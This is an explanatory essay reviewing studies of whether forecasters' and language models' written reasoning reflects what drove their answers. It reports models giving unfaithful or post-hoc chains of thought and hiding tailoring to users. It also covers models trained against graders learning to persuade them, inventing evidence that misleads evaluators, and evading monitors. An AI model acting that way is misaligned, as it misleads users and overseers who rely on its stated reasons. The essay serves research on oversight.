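Members of the hybrid group also had to earn good ratings for their rationales, but they received accuracy scores throughout the season, and individually they forecast about as well as the accuracy group. Writing for raters therefore probably did little harm by itself. Forecasters did worse when they had neither a reward for accuracy nor regular scores to learn from.

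Being held accountable at all may matter more than what forecasters are held accountable for. A separate group with no accountability had a worse Brier score (0.411) than a similar group judged on accuracy (0.282). Chang and colleagues warn that these two groups were not well matched, and only the group judged on accuracy had any training, although training made no significant difference to accuracy elsewhere in the experiment.

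Forecasters could also tag their comments to show which steps of the CHAMPS KNOW checklist they used. Those who reported using more steps were more accurate, and this held equally in all three groups. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to report the steps, was the least accurate. Careful forecasters may be more likely to use the checklist, in which case rewarding other people for using it won't make them as careful.

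A tag is also a self-report, and a forecaster who earns points for comparison classes has a reason to add one after choosing her forecast. But knowing that she will have to defend her reasoning may lead her to work through it first and base her forecast on it. Chang and colleagues did not test which happened, so it is unknown whether process accountability made the rationales more or less faithful.

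## Does a language model's written reasoning show what drove its forecast?

Researchers can change one piece of evidence in a language model's prompt, for example by removing an article, and see whether the chain of thought changes along with the forecast. This test doesn't work on a human forecaster, because she remembers her first attempt, while each run of a model starts from only the prompt.

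*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster, which the company Eternis trained on forecasting questions with outcome rewards. The questions ask for a short answer, such as the court where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear. Most prompts include passages from news articles, usually five. The model writes a chain of thought, then gives its answer and the probability that it is right. It doesn't write a separate rationale for the user, so the results concern only the chain of thought.

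### Removing an article

For each of 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt and ran the model three times on each shortened version. They compared the average probability from those runs with the average from three runs on the full prompt. They used the smaller version of the model, which has 8 billion parameters, while the largest open models have over a trillion.

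It is harder to tell whether the reasoning has changed, because the model words it differently on every run. The researchers scored the similarity of two texts by averaging a measure of shared words and a measure of shared character sequences. They then calculated

change in reasoning = similarity among full-prompt texts − similarity between full-prompt and shortened-prompt texts

Suppose the texts written with the full prompt have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another and 0.34 to the texts written without the article. The change is 0.40 minus 0.34, or 0.06. A change of zero or less means that removing the article altered the text no more than rerunning the model did.

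Across 1,303 article removals, changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the probability (rank correlation .215). The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond chance. In those 107 cases, the forecast appears to have depended on the article without the chain of thought showing it.

Some of the 107 may be noise, though, which a chain of thought couldn't be expected to explain. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted chance variation from the change in the text, but not from the change in the probability. If the model's stated probability varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, the averages of two sets of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time, even if removing the article had no effect. The researchers found the same share (460 of 1,303).

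Noise could also make the 23% too low. Even if removing an article has no real effect on the reasoning, the measured change should be above zero about half the time. So for every such case among the 107, the researchers may have counted another as a change.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of similarity. "The union has struck twice, so a strike is likely" and "The union has struck twice, so a strike is unlikely" share nine of their eleven distinct words, a score of 82%. Two texts that give the same reasons in different words would score much lower.

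Even an unchanged chain of thought may be reasonably faithful. If three articles report where the rapper will appear, losing one is a good reason to be less sure, and the chain of thought can still cite the other two. The test also tracks the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, so it misses some changes. If the model named one court at 60% with the article and a different court at 60% without it, the forecast would count as unchanged.

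The test is good evidence that the length and wording of a chain of thought are a poor guide to how much each article affected the forecast. The 23% figure is much less certain.

### Inserting a false article

The researchers also added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the prompts for 489 questions. Claude then judged whether each chain of thought mentioned the article and whether the reasoning accepted or rejected it.

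| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The forecast followed the false article, and the reasoning mentioned it | 81.2% |
| The forecast followed the false article, and the reasoning didn't mention it | 2.5% |
| The reasoning mentioned the false article, but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |

The model accepted nearly everything it read as true, but its chain of thought showed which article had misled it, so a reader could have seen which one to check.

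This looks far better than the 23% from the removal test, but the two tests set different standards. In this test, a question counted as "mentioned" if any of its three chains of thought cited the article, and a citation doesn't show how much weight the article had. In the removal test, the text had to change more than it would by chance. A false article written to mislead may also stand out more than the third of five genuine reports. The model may therefore name striking new evidence reliably but convey poorly how much an ordinary article contributed.

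### Answering without reasoning

In a third test, the researchers left the 32-billion-parameter version's chain of thought empty, so that it had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with reasoning, then compared the answers.

The immediate answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from a different news source. The model's confidence hardly depended on reasoning (on the main set, its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of .90). Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set, and by less on the other two. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

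So for most questions, the model could have produced its forecast before writing any reasoning. An early forecast can still be based on the reasons the model later writes down, so the reasoning isn't necessarily a post-hoc justification. If Mara reads that pay talks have collapsed and immediately thinks 80%, she isn't inventing a reason when she then writes that the talks have collapsed. The model likewise processes every article in the prompt before it begins its chain of thought. Forced answering therefore shows when a forecast was available, but not what it was based on.

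The kind of question also matters. The smaller version of the model was right on 86–94% of questions when an article contained the answer, and on only 26–33% when none did. If the articles don't name the court and the model doesn't know it, there may be little to reason about. There is more to reason about when estimating the chance of a ceasefire, because the model can combine base rates, recent events and the time left. A forecasting system that searches for news as it works also can't settle on an answer using evidence it hasn't found yet.

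### When does a model settle on its answer early?

Tests on other kinds of question suggest that early answers are common when the question is easy for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They stopped each chain of thought at various points and compared guesses of the final answer based on the model's internal state with guesses by a second language model that read the text written so far.

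On general-knowledge questions, the researchers could read the answer from the model's internal state near the beginning, long before the second model could find it in the text. They call this "performative" reasoning, because the text continues as if the model had not yet settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast between the two kinds of questions was weaker for GPT-OSS.

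Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal state also showed a large shift. A chain of thought that changes direction is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although the researchers couldn't consistently match each change in the text to an internal shift at the same moment.

They also found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to have the answer available earlier on the same general-knowledge questions. So we can't assume that a stronger forecaster's chain of thought would be more faithful than the small Eternis models'. A stronger model may need less reasoning to reach the same forecast, so more of the forecast may be settled before it writes its reasoning.

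Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and changed the early answer. They used five small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They could usually predict a model's final answer very well from its internal state just before the reasoning began. Their predictions were worse on logical deduction, where most of the models were also much more accurate with reasoning than without it.

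The researchers then pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite answer while it wrote. One model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, it called the sentence plausible, and its chain of thought included the claim that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

The invented fact shows how easily a model can produce reasons for an answer imposed on it. It doesn't show that models normally work this way, because the researchers kept pushing throughout the response, including at the final answer. The push rarely changed the answer of the one reasoning model they tried. A chain of thought can also override an early answer. When Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning on a task about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its correct answers,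 even though the models had hardly needed reasoning to get them right.

An early belief may also make the reasoning one-sided. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly small models favoured an answer before they reasoned. In their main analysis, strong beliefs went with shorter reasoning that mostly supported the chosen answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. One-sided evidence was a warning sign of inaccurate forecasts in ACE, and in a model's chain of thought it may also be a sign that the model strongly favoured an answer before reasoning.

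### What a probe can detect

Sarfati and colleagues read the forecasting model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier that leaves the model itself unchanged. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The probe combines these lists and computes

score = w · φ(X) + b

Here X contains all the activations from one layer, and φ condenses them into a single summary, for example by averaging over the text. The researchers trained the weights w and the constant b on forecasts with known outcomes, so that the score predicts whether the model's answer will be right.

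The probe was better calibrated than the model's own stated probabilities. When the model gave an answer a probability of about 93%, the answer was right 70% of the time, and when it gave about 75%, the answer was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe.

The paper's title suggests a bigger discovery about hidden knowledge than the results support. The probe was no better than the model's stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both would rank the right answer higher about 76% of the time. The stated probabilities therefore contained much the same information on the wrong scale, and a conversion table that, for example, turned 93% into 70% might have fixed most of the problem. On two GLM models, probes separated right from wrong answers better than the stated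 probabilities did. For one of them, this advantage was no longer clear once the researchers excluded runs where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

The researchers then used a probe to measure the effect of removing or inserting articles. Across all 1,792 cases, the probe's score and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of .565. The probe's score also moved in the right direction in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't visibly changed.

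The .565 isn't quite comparable with the .215 for the reasoning text, because .215 comes only from the removals, while .565 also includes the false articles. The probe is also expected to follow the stated probability, since both estimate whether the same answer is right. If the stated probability changed by chance on a particular run, the activations from that run could easily change with it, so the probe can't show that the 107 cases were real effects of the missing articles.

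The probe is more like a second reading of the model's confidence than the "lie detector" Sarfati and colleagues call it. It can reveal that something changed when the text looks the same, but it can't identify the article responsible, and it gives no evidence that the model was trying to conceal anything.

### Forecasts of events the model already knows about

A language model can also base a forecast on knowledge it isn't supposed to use. To avoid waiting years for outcomes, researchers often test models on past events and tell them to ignore anything they learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

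Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the outcomes were probably in the training data. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023. If the models had followed this instruction, their accuracy should have been about the same on both sets.

Without the instruction, the models were much more accurate on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage and left 52%.

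The older questions were only slightly easier for human forecasters on Metaculus, whose predictions from the first two weeks of each question had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. Questions about the last three months of 2024 provide another check, because those months fall before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions about events after both models' training data ended.

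The chains of thought gave almost no sign of this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the texts on the older questions. Two of the examples Li and colleagues print show the difference between reasoning that looks clean and reasoning that is faithful:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning was that such ceasefires are rare within a year, with 10–20% as a rough starting point. There was no ceasefire.
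- Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023. It cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should have ignored.

The second chain of thought broke the instruction, but it showed where the forecast came from. The first appears to follow the instruction, but it doesn't explain how 10–20% became 4%. There may have been good reasons for the lower number, so this example proves nothing by itself. The evidence against the clean texts is that their forecasts are too accurate on average, which doesn't identify the individual texts that hide something.

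Information about the outcome may have influenced which precedents the model selected, as hindsight does in people, without the model first retrieving the outcome and then making up an argument for it. In that case, the argument would have contributed to the forecast, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model had selected those precedents.

Three of the nine models had special training in reasoning. Their texts were slightly cleaner than those of the other six (98.8% against 98.2%), but their advantage on the older questions was larger (0.097 Brier points against 0.067). Li and colleagues suggest that the training teaches models to justify answers they already have. This is possible, but the comparison involves very few models, and those three may instead have remembered more.

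The study also found that, without an instruction to ignore anything, asking for reasoning made the models less accurate on questions whose outcomes they had probably seen and more accurate on the others. Reasoning therefore seems to improve forecasts when the outcome is unknown, which suggests that at least some models' written reasoning contributes to their forecasts.

### Reasons for contradictory answers

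Post-hoc reasoning can also appear without a hidden outcome or a planted article. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, plus one without the usual later training, thousands of paired questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

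Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. With the places swapped, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time arguing that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but no consistent rule about geography would produce both.

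The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one version than the other and leaned towards the same answer across similar questions. By this standard, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. These rates are probably low partly because the standard is strict. All three models are now well behind the best.

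Arcuschin and colleagues note that changing the order of the places might lead the model to recall different facts, in which case its contradictory reasoning could still reflect how it reached each answer. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's lean towards yes or no is partly visible in its internal state before it starts reasoning. Forecasting gives a model more room to switch arguments than geography does, because a forecaster can nearly always choose between several reasonable comparison classes.

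### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Many claims about unfaithful reasoning rest on a simpler test. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and pick out the cases where the model switches to A. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, they count it as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting an influence is different from misreporting it, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. In their main tests, on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. When they sampled repeatedly, however, some chains of thought did mention the hint. For one model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%. They also found that a chain of thought could carry part of the hint's influence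 on the answer without mentioning the hint.

The objection is fair, but the 90% offers little comfort to a reader. If each text independently mentions the hint with probability q, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions the professor reaches 90% when each attempt has only about a 13% chance of doing so. At that rate, someone who reads one chain of thought would find no mention of the professor about seven times in eight. For the other two models, the chance of a mention in 16 attempts stayed below 50%, and when the researchers hid the hint in the formatting, extra attempts hardly helped.

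How much an omission matters depends on how much the omitted information influenced the forecast. A forecaster can leave out a minor report and still give a faithful account, but if Mara describes the last two strikes and omits the market price she copied, her rationale is misleading even though every sentence may be true. The evidence on both sides fits the recommendation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not treat them as explanations of a model's answer without further checks.

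Reading the reasoning more carefully isn't an adequate check. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, using signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful ones to post-hoc reasoning. By the published counts, the answer was right for 76% of the chains labelled faithful and 48% of those labelled unfaithful.

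This suggests that visibly bad reasoning is a useful warning that an answer is wrong. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly, so their labels are open to the same objection Jacovi and Goldberg raised to human ratings. The forecasts about past events whose reasoning looked clean would probably have passed a check for visibly bad reasoning.

### Newer models, and evidence that arrives through tools

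Forecasting systems usually retrieve news through a search tool, whereas a hint test puts the hint in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave the models information about a user's preferences, such as emails that revealed the user's politics, and then asked for advice on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees.

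Every model was less likely to say it was tailoring its answer when the information came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1. Models also disclosed the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them disclose it more often.

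This resembles Mara's boss more than her newspaper. A forecasting system could learn from a client's emails that the client wants a low number, and its chain of thought would be less likely to mention that preference than if the client had stated it in the request. It's less clear that the finding applies to evidence about the world. Some of the apparent tailoring may be coincidence, because only about half of the answers matched the user's preference, and answers that ignored it could have matched nearly as often.

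There is less public evidence about the strongest closed models, whose developers hide the raw chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which reports that monitors are substantially less able to detect the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that most of its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes from tests in which it instructed them to. None of this evidence measures whether Astra's reasoning shows what drove an ordinary forecast.

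### Explanations written for users

Most of these findings concern chains of thought. In some older tests, the user would have seen the chain of thought, because the researchers asked the model to reason step by step in its reply. But people who consult a current model usually read a rationale, which can differ from the chain of thought, as Hao and colleagues found.

The best evidence on rationales written for users is more encouraging. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Several tasks resembled forecasting, such as predicting from a short profile whether an employee would soon leave a company. Other language models then predicted how the tested model would answer if one or two details in the profile were changed, once without its explanation and once with it.

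The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations.

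A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains information about its judgment that an outsider couldn't have guessed. The readers in the counsellor study had no such advantage over outsiders when they explained their ratings of intelligence.

The explanations still left most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected, and about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

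That looks like a principle invented for the occasion, but each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run isn't conclusive. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 might sometimes have swerved in the original case too. Its explanation would still have been a poor guide to its behaviour, but the sex of the pedestrians might not have been the hidden reason.

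## How can training on graded reasoning teach a model to persuade graders?

A language model's written reasons can differ from whatever produced its forecast, so training can improve the reasons without changing the forecast. How likely this is depends on what earns a high grade and on how developers use the grades.

We can treat a grade as the sum of two parts, soundness and appeal. Soundness covers the qualities that make a forecast more likely to be right, such as a relevant comparison class. Appeal covers surface qualities that please a grader whether or not the forecast is right, such as length or a confident tone.

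### Choosing the best of 16

Developers can use grades without any training. They have a model write 16 forecasts for the same question, each with a rationale, and keep the one with the highest grade. If the grades follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average.)

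How much accuracy comes with that grade depends on r, the correlation between grades and accuracy. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the grade, a candidate whose grade is z standard deviations above average has an expected accuracy rz standard deviations above average. So

expected gain in accuracy = 1.77 × r

The ACE readers' ratings correlated at .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and the automated score (the EQMs) correlated at .23.

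| Grader | r | Gain in grade | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE readers | .07 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
| Automated score | .23 | 1.77 | 0.41 |
| Perfect grader | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A rationale 1.77 standard deviations above average outranks about 96% of the pool. A forecast 0.12 standard deviations above average outranks about 55% of the pool, and one 0.41 above average outranks about 66%. Writing more candidates increases these gains only slowly. With 256 candidates instead of 16, the top grade is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the two gains in accuracy rise from 0.12 to 0.20 and from 0.41 to 0.65.

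The calculation assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with ratings, which is doubtful for the ACE readers because accuracy stopped rising with their ratings above the bottom third. Picking the top-rated candidate would then mostly avoid the worst ones, so the real gain would probably be below 0.12. The calculation also assumes that a correlation found across many people's rationales holds among 16 drafts by one model on one question. Such drafts may differ a lot in wording but very little in accuracy, which would make r lower.

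Luck makes these gains look smaller than they are. Because r compares grades with single outcomes, luck lowers it, but luck also widens the spread of the scores, and the two effects cancel out when the gain is measured in Brier points. Take the earlier pool in which half the forecasters correctly said 70% and half said 50%. A perfect grader's r was only about .15, and always choosing a 70% forecast improves the expected Brier score by just 0.02 over the pool's average. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, yet it is all the skill there was to gain. (The gain isn't 1.77 × .15 because these grades take only two values, so the best is one standard deviation above the mean. The 1.77 needs the bell curve.)

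The calculation's most important assumption is that the pool is fixed, meaning that the model wrote its drafts without learning anything from the grades. As long as r is positive in that pool and the relationship is linear, choosing drafts by grade does better on average than choosing at random, even if the grade mostly reflects a draft's appeal.

### Why training can do worse

Training changes the pool. A common method is the one that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used for models that answered everyday requests. The model writes eight answers to the same request, and a judge grades each one. The training signal for an answer is

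signal = (its grade − the group's average grade) / standard deviation of the group's grades

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely. The updated model then writes eight new answers to another request, and the process repeats for hundreds of steps.

Because of the division, a tiny bias can have a large effect. Suppose seven answers get 3.5 and one gets 3.6 because it sounds more confident. That answer's signal is about 2.6, exactly the same as if it had scored a whole point above the others. If all eight answers are equally sound, the model learns only what appeals to the grader. This may happen often in forecasting, because eight drafts based on the same news can easily differ in length and tone, but one is sounder than the rest only if it has new information or better reasoning.

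Training can make a model's reasoning less sound while raising its grade, as an invented example shows. Mara's firm replaces her with a language model that writes rationales of up to ten sentences for its forecasts of port strikes. Some sentences are checks that improve the forecast, such as finding out how often similar ports have had strikes. Others are embellishments that only look like checks, such as an impressive statistic with no bearing on the forecast. The grader gives one point for each check and two for each embellishment.

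| Draft | Checks | Embellishments | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| After training | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Before training, more careful drafts contain more checks and more embellishments, so the draft with the most checks gets the highest grade. But once a draft has ten sentences, replacing a check with an embellishment always raises the grade by one point. Training therefore pushes the model towards drafts with ten embellishments and no checks. Among ten-sentence drafts, the grade equals 20 minus the number of checks, so the correlation between grades and checks changes from perfectly positive before training to perfectly negative.

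Something similar could happen with length. Long rationales in the tournament were partly a sign of diligent forecasters, but a model rewarded for length would write more without becoming more diligent.

The example depends on embellishments earning more points than checks for the same effort, and on the two competing for space. If they didn't compete, training could increase both. Graders may also tire of embellishment, just as extra words impressed ACE readers less in long rationales than in short ones. Once further embellishment earns little, a sound argument may become the easier way to gain a point.

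### How easily can a text sway an LLM judge?

Most training uses LLM judges, because people are too slow and expensive to grade every draft. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 14 such judges scored wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive remarks, such as claims that an expert had validated the solution, most people agreed with it, or the judge had approved similar reasoning before.

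Every judge was susceptible to persuasion. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest increase in average score on a set of problems, 8% (from 3.88 to 4.19), after remarks about its own past judgments. For GPT-4o, the most resistant judge, the largest increase was 4.2%. Larger models were not much less susceptible, and warning the judges about persuasion only partly reduced its effect. Appeals to pity usually failed to raise the score and sometimes lowered it.

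These effects are small, and the judges are all old models now. But an extra 0.1 points for a remark unrelated to the maths is enough to steer training when the answers are otherwise equal. Unlike the researchers, a model in training would also try thousands of variations and keep whatever raised its score.

Fluent reasoning has a much larger effect on weak judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide whether short factual answers were right, with and without seeing the chain of thought that led to them. On one set of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered only 23.2% correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% of them as correct without the reasoning and 88.0% with it.

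The published figures allow a separate calculation for right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The two strongest results, from DeepSeek and Claude as judges, are a real improvement because these judges used the reasoning to find mistakes. But they also rejected more right answers, with Claude rejecting nearly half of them. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead of Qwen3-8B, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. A judge that catches a weak writer's mistakes may still be persuaded by a stronger writer, and training makes the writer stronger.

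Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. False facts had a stronger effect. Judges therefore respond to truth as well as fluency, so a model can't earn top marks from fluency alone.

### Leniency that accuracy figures hide

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a chart or medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the explanations, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote.

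| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Chain of thought | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy alone would not have shown that they were catching far fewer mistakes. Cai and colleagues measured the judges' ability to tell right from wrong separately from their willingness to accept an answer, and found a clear rise in willingness but no clear change in ability.

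The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, and the ones that other models rated as more rhetorical misled judges no more than the rest. Explanations misled judges when they gave apparently coherent support for the particular answer. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation copied from another question made them much stricter.

If every draft in training has a rationale, general leniency wouldn't by itself distort the training, because it would raise all the grades together. But the pattern suggests that a model would learn to write specific, coherent support for whatever answer it has chosen. That is close to confirmation bias, one of the clearest warning signs of a poor forecast in ACE.

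The open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini, but Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

### Can developers trust a judge's own reasons?

A judge's explanations of its grades can be as unfaithful as other rationales, so a developer who reads them may not catch these weaknesses. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. The researchers labelled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older software.

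When the researchers showed judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time, although the summaries stayed the same. Even when the verdict did not change between conditions, the explanations changed a lot, which suggests that the judges were composing new reasons for the same decision.

Judges who assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding still changed 76–82% of their verdicts, and they were more easily swayed by padding than judges who simply gave a verdict. In a third procedure, judges first wrote notes quoting evidence from the texts, then had to score the summaries using only those notes. These judges changed 5–22% of their verdicts.

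Part of this improvement may come from ties, because judges with locked notes correctly called most pairs equal and so had less to revise. Some of the other judges may also have changed their verdicts because a correction implied a mistake, since judges that gave an immediate verdict had hardly moved towards the false labels before the correction. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and models this small don't represent the best judges well. Their results are still a reason to test a judge by changing its input, as researchers do with forecasting models, rather than by reading the reasons it gives.

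### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on human graders is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. The two tasks were writing computer programs and answering questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice.

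For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained to imitate people's evaluations of such arguments and another trained to imitate general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

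| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one example, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

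When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The story results are weaker than they look, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories too short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer. The model usually couldn't find it either, so it could learn almost nothing except how to argue convincingly.

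Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

The critique included no human evaluators and no rerun of the setup that produced the 58.5%, so it doesn't show that people wouldn't be misled by a model trained on the full stories. It does show that the original result depended heavily on missing information. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators face similar limits.

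Forecasting often resembles the flawed version of the experiment, because neither the writer nor the grader knows whether the dockworkers will strike in June. They usually have some relevant evidence, which the cut stories mostly lacked. But when they have little of it, improving the model's argument may be much easier than improving its forecast.

### Training against LLM judges

More recent experiments replace the human graders with models. Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality, and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three small language models to get high scores from these judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score their outputs as an independent check.

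Models trained against a judge that gave a score straight away eventually earned close to the maximum from that judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved at first and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

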